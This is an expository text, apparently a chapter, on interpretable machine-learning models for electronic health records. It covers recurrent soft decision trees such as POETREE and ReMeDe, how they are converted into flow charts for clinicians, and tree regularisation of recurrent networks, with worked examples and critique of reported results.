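Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Predict and Interpret Health Risk using EHR through Typical Patients*, addressed patients with few visits or many missing results. Their model supplements these sparse records with information from typical patients, and it improved every score on three real datasets. A patient with a rare illness poses a different problem, because borrowing from typical patients could make the prediction worse.

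It would help if a model at least showed when it had no good match, as ProSeNet does when all its similarities are close to zero. Cai and colleagues' model applies softmax to its prototype scores, so the weights always add up to one, and some prototype will look important even for a patient who resembles none of them. For example, two prototypes with scores of 3 and 1 receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two with scores of −3 and −5.

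A hospital could set a minimum similarity below which the program gives no prediction. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a related method for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The method ties each risk estimate to a group of similar past patients and lets the model abstain in a way clinicians can inspect. Patients with rare diseases would often get no prediction, but that is still safer than a confident prediction based on the wrong patients.

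Abstaining also depends on the encoder, which is trained to separate patients who deteriorate from those who don't, so it may not have learned to distinguish a rare lung disease from ordinary pneumonia. If it gives both nearly the same embedding, a patient with the rare disease will appear to have an excellent match.

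## How a recurrent decision tree makes a prediction

A decision tree is a flow chart that a computer builds from past cases. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues developed a well-known medical one that identifies heart attack patients who are likely to die within 30 days. They used the records of 215 patients at a San Diego hospital, which covered 19 facts about each person, but the tree uses only three. According to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, these are the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, their age, and whether they have sinus tachycardia, a type of fast heartbeat. The tree was more accurate than any other test known at the time.

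The blood pressure question depends on someone having already condensed a day of readings into one number. An ordinary tree needs such hand-built summaries of a patient's history because it takes a fixed number of inputs.

Matsson and colleagues use the example of an arthritis patient to illustrate two common ways to shorten a history. The patient's disease activity scores at five visits are 4.7, 10.5, 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1. If the tree receives only the last three visits, it misses the peak of 10.5. If it receives only the highest score so far, it misses the steady rise since visit 3. Marton and Schneider (2025) point out in *Decision Trees That Remember* that however long the window of recent visits is, the event that matters may have happened before it.

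A recurrent decision tree instead learns its own summary of the past, as an RNN does.

### Why the branches have to be soft

The standard algorithm for building a decision tree does not work for a tree with memory. It tries every input and threshold, keeps the question that best separates patients with different outcomes, and repeats this within each resulting group. It scores each question by how much the split immediately reduces a measure of how mixed the groups are. A common measure is the Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared outcome shares. If 20 of 100 patients die, the impurity is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. If a blood pressure question then puts 14 of the deaths in a group of 20 patients and the other 6 in a group of 80, the average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to about 0.20. But storing information at visit 3 may not improve any prediction until visit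 6, and a score based on immediate improvement misses that benefit.

An RNN learns what to remember by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights step by step and requires predictions that change smoothly as the weights change. In an ordinary tree, raising a fever threshold from 38.0 to 38.1 °C changes nothing for most patients and abruptly sends a few down a different branch, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

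A soft decision tree solves this problem by taking each branch with a probability. At node $n$, the probability of going right is

$$p_n(x) = \sigma(w_n \cdot x + b_n), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $w_n$ is a list of weights, one for each input, and $b_n$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Irsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın tested this kind of tree on ten datasets in *Soft decision trees* (2012). It was significantly more accurate than an ordinary tree and used fewer nodes.

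Suppose a soft tree predicts whether doctors will give antibiotics to an intensive care patient. The patient's temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the white blood cell count is 0.8 above. At the top node, the weights are 1.6 and 0.5 and the constant is −0.6. The score is 1.6 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.2, which gives a 0.9 probability of going right. The next node on the right has its own weights and gives a probability of 0.7. The node on the left gives 0.2. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path:

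| Leaf | Path | Probability of reaching it | Probability of antibiotics stored in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 2 | left, right | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 3 | right, left | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.4 |
| 4 | right, right | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.9 |

The numbers in the last column are fixed after training. A patient's data affect only which leaf the patient is likely to reach.

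One way to turn this table into a prediction is to average all four leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each, which gives a 69% chance of antibiotics. Another is to use only the most probable leaf, which gives 90%. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, found that averaging was slightly more accurate, but they used the single leaf because its explanation is much shorter. In a full tree with five levels of questions, the path to one leaf passes through 5 nodes, while the average depends on all 31.

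Even a short path can be hard to read, because each question depends on a weighted sum of all the inputs. Soft trees can also be less accurate than neural networks. On handwritten digits, Frosst and Hinton's eight-level tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy, compared with 99.21% for a neural network. Training the tree partly on the network's predictions raised its accuracy to 96.76%.

### Carrying the past forward

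Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, gave the soft tree a memory and used it to model treatment policies. The name stands for Policy Extraction through decision Trees. At each visit $t$, the inputs are the new observations $X_t$ and a history vector $h_t$, which summarises the earlier visits. The model finds the most probable leaf, $\ell$, and reads three things from it:

$$\hat{A}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta_a^{\ell}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(\theta_h^{\ell}), \qquad \tilde{X}_{t+1} = \tanh(\theta_x^{\ell})$$

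Each leaf stores numbers $\theta$ and outputs the probability of each action the doctor might take, the history vector for the next visit, and the observations predicted for that visit. The same tree processes every visit, and only its inputs change.

One of Pace and colleagues' experiments uses an invented treatment rule that is simple enough to follow by hand. The doctor treats a patient if any of the last three tests was positive. A tree with four leaves and a history vector of just one number could do this:

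| Leaf | Who reaches it | Action | Next history number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Test positive | Treat | 0.9 |
| B | Test negative, history above 0.7 | Treat | 0.5 |
| C | Test negative, history between 0.3 and 0.7 | Treat | 0 |
| D | Test negative, history below 0.3 | Do not treat | 0 |

For a patient who tests positive only at visit 2, the tree produces this sequence:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 |
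|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | negative | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| History number on arrival | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaf | D | A | B | C | D |
| Action | none | treat | treat | treat | none |

The history number counts down from the last positive test, and treatment stops after three visits. A reader can work this out from the leaf table because the example has only one history number and a person chose its values. Pace and colleagues' model of scan ordering used eight learned numbers, whose meaning is no more obvious than that of the numbers in an RNN's memory.

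Because each leaf stores a fixed history vector, a tree with eight leaves can pass on at most eight different summaries of a patient's past, far fewer than an RNN's memory can represent. Pace and colleagues also tried leaves that calculate the next history vector from the old one, for example with $h_{t+1} = \tanh(\theta_h^{\ell} + \Theta_r^{\ell} h_t)$, where $\Theta_r^{\ell}$ is a table of weights. For scan ordering, the most complicated version needed about 850 parameters and was no more accurate than the simple one, which needed about 130. For the invented treatment rule, they had to use the formula above because training with fixed vectors was difficult. The difficulty was in finding suitable vectors, since the four-leaf example shows that fixed vectors can express the rule.

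The past affects a prediction by shifting the thresholds. Suppose a node's score is 2 × temperature − 77 + 2 × history. When the history number is 0, a patient is more likely to go right than left if the temperature is above 38.5 °C. When it is 0.5, the threshold drops to 38.0 °C. At any one node, history only adds a constant to the score and cannot change how much weight temperature has. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, consider this too limited. But a shifted threshold near the top of the tree can send a patient down a different branch, where the nodes have different weights.

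### What training rewards

The main part of the training loss penalises leaves that give a low probability to what the doctor did:

$$L = -\sum_{\ell} P_{\ell}(h_t, X_t)\,\log \hat{a}_{\ell}(A_t)$$

$P_{\ell}$ is the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$, and $\hat{a}_{\ell}(A_t)$ is the probability that this leaf gives to the doctor's actual decision. If the doctor gave antibiotics to the intensive care patient above, the loss is 0.63 × 0.105 + 0.27 × 0.916 + 0.02 × 0.693 + 0.08 × 2.303 = 0.51. Leaf 1 strongly predicts no antibiotics, so it contributes more than a third of this loss even though the patient had only an 8% chance of reaching it. Gradient descent can lower the loss by making such patients less likely to reach leaf 1, or by changing the probabilities in the leaves.

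All the leaves therefore take part in training, although the model uses only one to make a prediction. Pace and colleagues also tried training on the most probable leaf alone and got similar results.

The model's expected observations have a loss of their own:

$$L_x = \delta_1 \lVert X_{t+1} - \tilde{X}_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \delta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}, X_{t+1}) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}, \tilde{X}_{t+1})\big)$$

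The first term is the squared error in the forecast. In the second, $\pi$ is the set of action probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two such sets are. Suppose the model predicts a temperature of 37.9 °C and the actual temperature is 38.1 °C. The squared error is small, but if the tree has a threshold at 38.0 °C, the two temperatures could lead to different actions, and the second term penalises that. The multipliers $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the weight of each term.

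This forecast is the only part of POETREE that concerns what happens to the patient. Its average error in predicting the next observations was 13% for the Alzheimer's patients and 26% for the intensive care patients. The model learns only what usually followed each treatment in the records, although Pace and colleagues say the forecast captures the expected effects of a treatment. Doctors give antibiotics to sicker patients, so the forecast could show treated patients doing worse than untreated ones even if the drugs helped.

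Training can also get stuck when a node sends almost every patient the same way. The sigmoid is nearly flat at that point, so gradient descent makes hardly any progress. To prevent this, Frosst and Hinton added a penalty based on $\alpha$, the average share of patients that a node sends to the right:

$$C = -\lambda\, 2^{-d}\,\big[\,0.5\log\alpha + 0.5\log(1-\alpha)\,\big]$$

The factor after $\lambda\,2^{-d}$ is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for a split of 99 to 1. The penalty halves with each level of depth $d$ because an uneven split may be appropriate low in the tree, where each node has few patients. Pace and colleagues kept this penalty, although it made little difference in their experiments.

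### Growing the tree

Gradient descent can adjust the numbers in a tree but cannot decide how many questions the tree should have. *Regularizing Soft Decision Trees* describes an incremental method in which the program keeps replacing leaves with small subtrees for as long as this improves the model. Pace and colleagues use a version of it:

1. Start with a small tree and train it.
2. Replace one leaf with a new question and two leaves. These begin as slightly altered copies of the old leaf, so that the tree does not lose what it has already learned.
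3. Train the new part, then measure the AUROC on validation patients, who are not in the training data. Keep the split if the score has improved. Otherwise, restore the old leaf and do not split it again.
4. When there are no more leaves to try, retrain the whole tree.
5. Remove branches that validation patients are unlikely to reach.

Pace and colleagues limited the trees to five levels of questions. For scan ordering, the finished trees averaged 3.3 levels and had about 40% fewer parameters than complete trees of the same depth. With half the training data, the average fell to 2.4 levels, so the procedure added questions only when there was enough data to support them.

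Growing a tree took about three and a half minutes. Pace and colleagues call the training "temperamental" because from some random starting points the tree never improved, so they restarted training whenever the loss had not fallen by more than 5% after five passes through the data.

Training can also start from a tree based on existing medical knowledge. Pace and colleagues worked with a physician to convert a published guideline on investigating Alzheimer's disease into a starting tree. With this starting tree, training took about 30% less time and the AUPRC for scan ordering rose from 0.82 to 0.84, but the AUROC stayed at 0.62.

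### How well it imitated doctors

Pace and colleagues tested POETREE on three tasks, all of which involve predicting a doctor's next action.

For 1,625 people in ADNI, the model predicted whether the doctor would order an MRI scan at each visit. The only observations it had were a dementia rating (normal, questionable or severe) and the size of the hippocampus from any scan at the previous visit. The hippocampus is a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

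The model used eight measurements, including temperature, white blood cell count and blood pressure, to predict antibiotic prescriptions over up to six time steps for 4,222 intensive care patients in MIMIC.

The third dataset, SYNTH, contained 1,000 simulated patients whose doctor followed the three-test rule. Each patient had ten irrelevant measurements as well as the test result.

The comparison models included an LSTM (labelled RNN in the table below), a static tree that uses only the current visit, and INTERPOLE, an earlier interpretable model. INTERPOLE places each patient on a map of possible disease states and divides the map into regions with different actions.

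| | POETREE | RNN | INTERPOLE | Static tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI scans, AUROC | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| ADNI scans, AUPRC | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ADNI scans, Brier score | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MIMIC antibiotics, AUROC | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| MIMIC antibiotics, Brier score | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| SYNTH treatment, AUROC | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 | not reported |
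| SYNTH treatment, Brier score | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | not reported |

POETREE performed about as well as the RNN and much better than the static tree, which was close to chance on both real tasks. On ADNI, the AUROC gap between POETREE and the RNN was 0.03, smaller than the RNN's standard error of 0.04. The gaps on the other tasks are also within the reported uncertainty, including the RNN's better Brier score on MIMIC. The AUPRC of 0.82 partly reflects how common scans were in ADNI, where even the static tree reached 0.72.

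POETREE's tie with the RNN means less because that RNN was probably poor. On almost the same tasks, Deuschel and colleagues trained RNNs that reached an AUROC of 0.72 for scans and 0.83 for antibiotics. Plain logistic regression scored 0.66 for scans, also higher than POETREE. They copied POETREE's published scores rather than rerunning it, and their version of the antibiotics data had slightly fewer patients and one fewer measurement. Such small differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.15. INTERPOLE also seems to have done unusually badly in Pace and colleagues' experiments, since its developers had reported 0.60 for scans.

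The large gap for antibiotics may come from a missing input. Deuschel and colleagues give their networks the doctor's earlier decisions, and the biggest difference they found between patients was whether the patient was already on antibiotics. Doctors usually continue a course once they have started it. Pace and colleagues define a patient's history as including past actions, but in their published equations the tree receives only the new observations and the history vector from the last leaf. The eight measurements do not include earlier antibiotics, so the model apparently had no direct information about whether the patient was already taking them. In the ADNI task, where the gap is smaller, the observations include the previous scan's result, which shows whether there was a scan.

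Matsson and colleagues later ran an independent test on four treatment tasks, and the recurrent tree scored below an RNN on all of them.

### Three patients and their scans

To show what a doctor could learn from the scan model, Pace and colleagues followed three typical ADNI patients through the tree.

Patient A has a normal dementia rating and a hippocampus of average size. The model predicts no further scans, but it may predict one if the rating gets worse. Patient B has questionable impairment and a small hippocampus, and the model predicts another scan at each visit to follow the disease. Because of B's history, the model may predict another scan at later visits if the dementia rating changes, even if a scan shows an acceptable hippocampus. Once the rating becomes severe, the model stops predicting scans. Patient C already has severe dementia and a small hippocampus at the first visit,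 so the model predicts no scans.

This agrees with the published guideline, under which investigations continue only until the diagnosis is certain. INTERPOLE could not reproduce this pattern. It predicted few scans for healthy patients and frequent scans for mildly impaired ones, but could not predict fewer scans for patients with confirmed dementia.

The model also outputs a confidence level. This was low for patient A, whose doctors have to weigh the value of a scan against its cost, and rose over time for patient C. The model calculates its confidence by averaging all the leaves, so the path on the screen does not fully explain the figure. In the antibiotics example, the path leads to a leaf with a value of 90%, but the model's overall confidence would be 69%.

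Pace and colleagues then looked for visits at which the model was at least 90% certain of a scan but the doctor did not order one. These made up 8.4% of all visits. In some cases a scan followed later, and the researchers concluded that doctors had investigated 6.7% of patients late. INTERPOLE's developers had found a similar figure, 6.5%. Late scans were more common in groups at higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, such as women, people over 75 and people with the ApoE4 gene variant.

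Pace and colleagues say that such visits may reveal flaws in care, and they cite the model's low Brier score of 0.18 as evidence that its confidence is well calibrated. The score is weak evidence, because if three visits in four included a scan, a model that predicted 75% for everyone would score 0.19. The study's protocol also scheduled some of the ADNI scans, so a missing scan may reflect the schedule or a missed appointment. A doctor could review the flagged visits, but a flag does not show that anyone made a mistake.

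Pace and colleagues also used the model's forecasts of the next visit to identify scans that added little. They counted a scan as uninformative if its result was similar to the previous one, as the model had forecast. Such scans were more common in patients who were already ill, whose condition the model could usually predict without another scan.

### Five clinicians' scores

Five practising UK clinicians of different seniority rated how well they could understand each model's decision-making process, from 0 to 10. They did not know which model Pace and colleagues had developed. The static tree averaged 9.3, POETREE 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and the RNN 0.3, and all five ranked the models in the same order.

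The RNN was unlikely to score well, because the clinicians saw its memory as a list of eight decimals for each visit, which are meaningless to a doctor. The comparison between the more readable models is more useful. The clinicians said POETREE's flow chart was closest to their own way of working, in which they eliminate possible diagnoses or treatments one at a time, but they found the history vector hard to interpret, especially with the more complicated leaves.

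Pace and colleagues also tested designs that use separate models for the history and the decision. When an RNN summarised the history and a tree made the decision, the readability score fell to 5.0 and the AUPRC was 0.83. With one tree for the history and another for the decision, the readability score was 6.3 and the AUPRC was 0.80. The single recurrent tree was the easiest to read of the designs with a memory, with almost no loss of accuracy.

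Pace and colleagues acknowledge that five clinicians are too few for a reliable result. The clinicians rated a simplified diagram in which each question uses one variable, but the AUROC of 0.62 is for the tree before this simplification, which reduces accuracy somewhat. They scored how well they felt they understood each model, and nobody asked them to predict what it would do for a new patient or to find an error in it.

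Pace and colleagues do not expect recurrent trees to work for histories as complex as speech or written language. They suggest that the trees did well on hospital records because these are sparse and mix different types of information, which often suits decision trees. A model that used doctors' notes as well as test results would probably need a different kind of memory.

### A later version with yes-or-no questions

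Marton and Schneider's model, ReMeDe (Recurrent Memory Decision Trees), uses yes-or-no questions instead of soft branches. Each question compares one input, or one number in the memory, with a threshold, and each case follows a single path. They describe it as the first tree with a trained memory of this kind, but POETREE already had a trained history vector in 2022, so the new part is the yes-or-no questions.

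To train such a tree, the program makes its predictions with yes-or-no answers but calculates the gradient as if each node had given a smooth probability. This trick is called the straight-through estimator. The leaves also treat the memory differently:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + g_{\ell}\,\tanh(W_{\ell} X_t), \qquad g_{\ell} \in \{0, 1\}$$

The leaf adds new information to the memory when the gate $g_{\ell}$ is 1 and leaves the memory unchanged when the gate is 0. The full model has a separate gate for each number in the memory. POETREE replaces its history vector at every visit, so a warning about the liver is kept only if each new leaf carries it over. In ReMeDe, as in an LSTM, a gate of 0 can preserve the warning.

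One of the trained trees is small enough to follow. Its task was to report, when a signal appeared, whether the first number in a sequence was positive or negative, ignoring the noise in between. The tree's memory is a single number that starts at 0 and can be updated only while it is between −0.23 and 0.13. The first update multiplies the input by about 38, which usually pushes the memory out of this range, so later noise cannot change it. When the signal arrives, the tree answers according to whether the memory is above or below −0.23.

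ReMeDe and an LSTM both reached 100% accuracy on five tasks of this type, and ReMeDe's trees averaged 26 nodes, including the leaves. Always guessing the most common answer for each position scored 88% to 93%. All five tasks were artificial, and the four that involved recalling a first number had delays of at most seven steps. Marton and Schneider present the work as a proof of concept and did not test it on patient records. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a dissertation on yes-or-no trees trained this way, still lists recurrent versions for time series as future research.

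## Turning a trained recurrent tree into one a person can read

Each node of the tree that Pace and colleagues trained uses a weighted sum of all the measurements and history numbers, while each step in the flow chart they showed to clinicians is a yes-or-no question about one measurement. To turn the tree into the flow chart, they fold the history into the thresholds, drop all but one measurement at each node and prune the branches that few patients reach.

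### Folding the history into the thresholds

Take a node with one history number $h$ and one measurement $x$, whose score is $2x + h - 3$. The history number is already known when the patient arrives, so it can join the constant. If $h$ is 0, the score is $2x - 3$ and the threshold for $x$ is 1.5. If $h$ is 1, the score is $2x - 2$ and the threshold is 1.0. With several history numbers, the new constant is

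$$b' = b + \sum_i w_i h_i$$

where $b$ is the old constant and $w_i$ is the weight of history number $h_i$.

This step loses nothing, but the resulting flow chart is valid for only one history. For example, if $x$ is temperature, with a mean of 37.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, the printed threshold is 38.2 °C when the history number is 0 and 37.8 °C when it is 1.

### Keeping one measurement per question

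Now suppose the node also gives the white blood cell count, $y$, a weight of 1.5. For a patient with a history number of 1, the score is $2x + 1.5y - 2$. The conversion keeps only the measurement with the largest weight, $w_{\max}$, and the question becomes

$$x_{\max} > -\frac{b'}{w_{\max}}$$

(If the weight is negative, the question is whether the measurement is below the threshold.) Here temperature has the largest weight, so the printed question is whether it is more than 1.0 standard deviation above average. Two patients show what this leaves out:

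| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| White blood cell count | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Full score | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| More likely direction in the trained tree | right | left |
| Direction in the flow chart | left | right |

In the trained tree, patient 1's high white cell count makes up for a temperature just below the threshold, and patient 2's low count outweighs the fever. The flow chart leaves out the white cell count, so it sends both patients down the opposite branch. Leaving the count out amounts to assuming it is average, so most of the mistakes are on patients with unusual counts.

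Each leaf forecasts values for the next visit. Pace and colleagues recover part of the loss by using the forecast white cell count in the threshold instead of an average. If the forecast for patient 1 was 0.8, the temperature threshold drops to (2 − 1.5 × 0.8)/2 = 0.4, and the patient goes right, as in the trained tree. If the forecast for patient 2 was −0.6, the threshold rises to 1.45 and the patient goes left. The correction is only as accurate as the forecast, and it makes the threshold change for one more reason that the chart does not explain.

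### Pruning

Some converted questions have only one possible answer. Suppose a node's score is $0.3x + 5h - 1$ and the history number $h$ is 0.5. The threshold for $x$ is then −5 standard deviations, which every real patient exceeds. The history alone determines the answer, so the left branch can be removed.

Other branches contradict each other. In one converted scan tree, patients with a small hippocampus went right, but going right again required a hippocampus that was not small, so no patient could meet both conditions. The trained tree could contain this combination because every patient reached every branch with some probability and each node also used other measurements.

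Pace and colleagues remove any branch that patients in the validation data reach with an average probability below 5%. They report that this reduces accuracy by less than 2%, which they call virtually nil. However, the rule removes rare branches as well as impossible ones. If 3% of patients had a dangerous condition that needed different treatment, the rule would remove their branch.

### What the conversion costs

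The percentages below are the share of doctors' decisions that each version predicted correctly.

| | Scans (ADNI) | Antibiotics (MIMIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tree | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| One measurement per question | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| With forecasts of the dropped measurements | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| With actual values of the dropped measurements | 76.9% | 77.8% |

The standard errors are up to one percentage point, so the forecasts may not have helped. The version in the last row puts the dropped measurements back into the thresholds, so it can't be used as a simple flow chart, but it helps show where the loss comes from. With the actual values in the threshold, the answer to each question matches the sign of the full score. The remaining gap of 0.7 points for scans and 2.1 for antibiotics must therefore have another cause, probably the change from probabilities to yes-or-no answers.

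That change can lead to a different leaf. Suppose the top node gives a 55% probability of going right. The node on the right divides its patients 60 to 40, so its two leaves have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.22. The node on the left divides its patients 90 to 10, so one of its leaves has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.41. The trained tree uses that leaf because it is the most probable. A reader who follows the more likely answer at each question goes right at the top and never reaches that leaf.

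A poor model can still achieve high accuracy on the scan task. A tree with no memory also predicted 75% of the scan decisions correctly, although it ranked patients little better than chance. The conversion lowered the recurrent tree's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.59, losing a quarter of its lead over random ranking, which scores 0.5.

Pace and colleagues tried two ways of training a tree that would need less simplification. In one, they penalised the size of the weights so that each node would depend mainly on one measurement. The penalty was very light at first and ten thousand times stronger by the end of training. The trained and converted trees then both had an AUROC of 0.52. Conversion did not reduce performance because the trained tree had already lost almost all its ability to rank patients. A lighter penalty worked better on simulated patients with 15 measurements, where it lowered the trained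 tree's accuracy by 0.7% and raised the converted tree's by 5%.

The other method gave each node a separate threshold for every measurement and multiplied the resulting probabilities, so that a patient should go right only if they met all the conditions. This tree reached an AUROC of 0.56 for scans. Multiplying may be part of the problem. If a patient meets each of eight conditions with a probability of 0.9, the probability of going right is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The trained tree would then give the left branch a higher probability, even though the patient meets every printed threshold.

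Matsson and colleagues found that the conversion "drastically reduced" the performance of their own trees, and they left it out. Their scores for recurrent trees therefore come from the version with weighted sums, which a clinician cannot read as a flow chart.

The larger loss is probably due to the number of measurements. Pace and colleagues had at most eight in their real data and warned that the approximation gets worse as the number grows. Matsson and colleagues had up to 37. The worst case is a node that gives equal weight to unrelated measurements. If the measurements follow a bell curve and the node divides patients in half, a question about just one measurement sends 75% of patients the same way as the full node when there are two measurements, 62% when there are eight, and 55% when there are 37, compared with 50% by chance.

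A hospital would also have to decide which version makes the predictions. If the converted tree makes them, the clinician can read the actual calculation but gets the lower accuracy. If the trained tree makes them and the screen shows the converted tree, the display is a post-hoc explanation and will sometimes be wrong. On the scan data, the two versions must disagree on at least 2.9% of decisions, the difference in their accuracy before the correction. The true figure is probably higher, because decisions that only the converted tree gets right shrink the accuracy difference but are still disagreements.

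### A moving threshold without a reason

After the conversion, a clinician can see that the temperature threshold for antibiotics was 38.2 °C at one visit and 37.8 °C at the next, but not why it moved. In the antibiotics model, Pace and colleagues found that the temperature threshold changed over time and interpreted this as an adjustment for whether the patient was already likely to have an infection. That is plausible, but the history numbers have no labels, so the same shift could reflect kidney function or the time since admission. Each node also has its own history weights, so one change in the history can make the temperature threshold easier to meet and the blood pressure threshold harder to meet.

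The simplest version of the model allows a partial solution because each leaf stores a fixed history vector. A tree with eight leaves can therefore produce at most nine flow charts, one for the first visit and one for each leaf. A hospital could print all nine and write under each leaf which chart to use at the next visit. Nobody would have to interpret the vector, because the leaf reached at the previous visit determines it.

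A clinician could follow one patient through these charts fairly easily, but a committee would have to compare nine charts to understand the whole policy. Because the thresholds differ between charts, two patients with different results can also reach the same leaf, and the model treats their pasts as identical from then on. The method fails for leaves that calculate the new history from the old one, and the researchers needed such leaves for their simulated patients.

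Another option is to shorten the history vector. Pace and colleagues found that cutting it from eight numbers to one lowered accuracy by less than 5%, and a single number is easy to plot over time. They also suggest placing each history on a map whose corners stand for known conditions, as in the earlier model INTERPOLE. But the clinicians in their survey criticised INTERPOLE's triangular map, saying that patients fall along a continuum of severity and that a triangle hides the usual progression from normal memory through mild impairment to dementia.

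### Trees that need no conversion

Marton and Schneider's ReMeDe uses yes-or-no questions from the start of training, so the trained tree needs no conversion before a person can read it. Each node has a selection score and a threshold for every input and every memory number, and it tests only the one with the highest score. Training can change both the selected variable and its threshold. ReMeDe's training penalises the errors of the readable tree itself, whereas POETREE's does not account for the tree's later simplification.

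On the five artificial tasks where ReMeDe matched an LSTM, the trees began with six levels of questions, and the researchers then removed redundant paths. This left an average of about 20 to 23 nodes for the four tasks that required recalling a single sign, and about 44 for the fifth, which required repeating an earlier block of values. A task that requires remembering more may therefore need a tree too large to understand at a glance.

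ReMeDe makes the tree's questions readable, but the memory may still be hard to interpret because each update draws on a weighted sum of all the current inputs. The small published tree is legible because it has only one input. With hospital data, an update might combine temperature, creatinine and blood pressure, so the question "Is memory number 3 above 0.2?" would test a single variable that no clinician could name.

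The update rule also has no separate way to erase a memory number. To cancel an old warning, a leaf has to add an amount of the opposite sign, so the number's current value may be the sum of amounts added for several unrelated events. A developer could limit each memory number to one measurement, which would make it much easier to label but possibly less useful for prediction.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

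A different approach is to keep the recurrent network but train it so that a small, ordinary decision tree can imitate it. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Sparsity*, call this tree regularisation. They used gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and minimised

$$\sum_{n,t}\mathrm{loss}(y_{nt}, \hat{y}_{nt}) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

The first part is the usual prediction error, added up over patients $n$ and time steps $t$. The second part, $\Omega(W)$, measures how long a tree would have to be to imitate a network with weights $W$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. The program calculates $\Omega$ as follows:

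1. Run the network on the training patients and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit an ordinary decision tree that predicts the network's answers from the patients' measurements.
3. Count the questions on each patient's path and take the average.

If 60% of cases reach a leaf after two questions and 40% after five, $\Omega$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2.

Gradient descent can't use this number directly because it jumps as the network's weights change. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. It learns from examples collected during training and from networks with random weights. Its estimate changes smoothly enough for gradient descent to use.

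They tested the method on the hourly records of 11,786 sepsis patients from MIMIC and on data from 53,236 patients with HIV. The table shows two of the five sepsis tasks: death, which is an outcome for the patient, and mechanical ventilation, which doctors decide to give.

| Penalty strength | AUROC, death in hospital | AUROC, ventilation | Average questions, all five tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
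| None | 0.733 | 0.878 | 94 |
| 70 | 0.736 | 0.881 | 61 |
| 2,000 | 0.723 | 0.834 | 48 |
| 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.675 | 26 |
| Ordinary decision tree, no network | 0.702 | 0.851 | 76 |

A moderate penalty shortened the imitating trees by about a third without visibly reducing accuracy. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, and at a strength of 5,000 the network did worse than an ordinary tree with longer paths. The results were better for HIV, where the imitating trees at the same strength needed 24 questions in total, compared with 62 for ordinary trees, and the AUROC for predicting death was almost the same (0.758 against 0.760).

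These AUROCs are for the network, not the small tree that a clinician would read. On the medical tasks in *Beyond Sparsity*, the tree gave the same answer as the network in 81% to 93% of test cases, with the lowest agreement for death in hospital. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations therefore still applies, even though the training improves the approximation. A hospital can at least run both models and warn the clinician when their predictions differ.

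High agreement with the network can also be easy to achieve. In one published example, about the highest dose of blood pressure drugs, the network gave the same answer for 98% of the hours in the data, so a tree with no questions that always gave that answer would have matched it equally often.

A bigger limitation for a model of patient histories is that the researchers fit the tree only to the measurements at each time step, while the network also uses its memory. The published sepsis trees contain only current values, such as age, oxygen level and kidney function. At the arthritis patient's visit 4, such a tree would use the normal ALT of 27 but not the earlier 95. If the network recommended against methotrexate because of the earlier result, the tree could not show that reason. A strong penalty may also reduce the network's use of its memory, because the tree cannot easily imitate predictions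 that depend on the past.

A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees said they helped him judge whether to trust the network. He found it sensible that the ventilation tree used measures of breathing. The tree for predicting death in hospital puzzled him, because it gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

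The trees in the supplement to Wu and colleagues' paper suggest a simpler explanation, that the printed labels are reversed. One tree labels patients with fairly good kidney function and no serious build-up of acid in the blood as dying within 90 days, and these patients account for 73% of the hours. Both this tree and the one that puzzled the specialist would make medical sense with the labels swapped. If so, people could see the odd result because the tree was readable, but they explained it as something other than a mistake.

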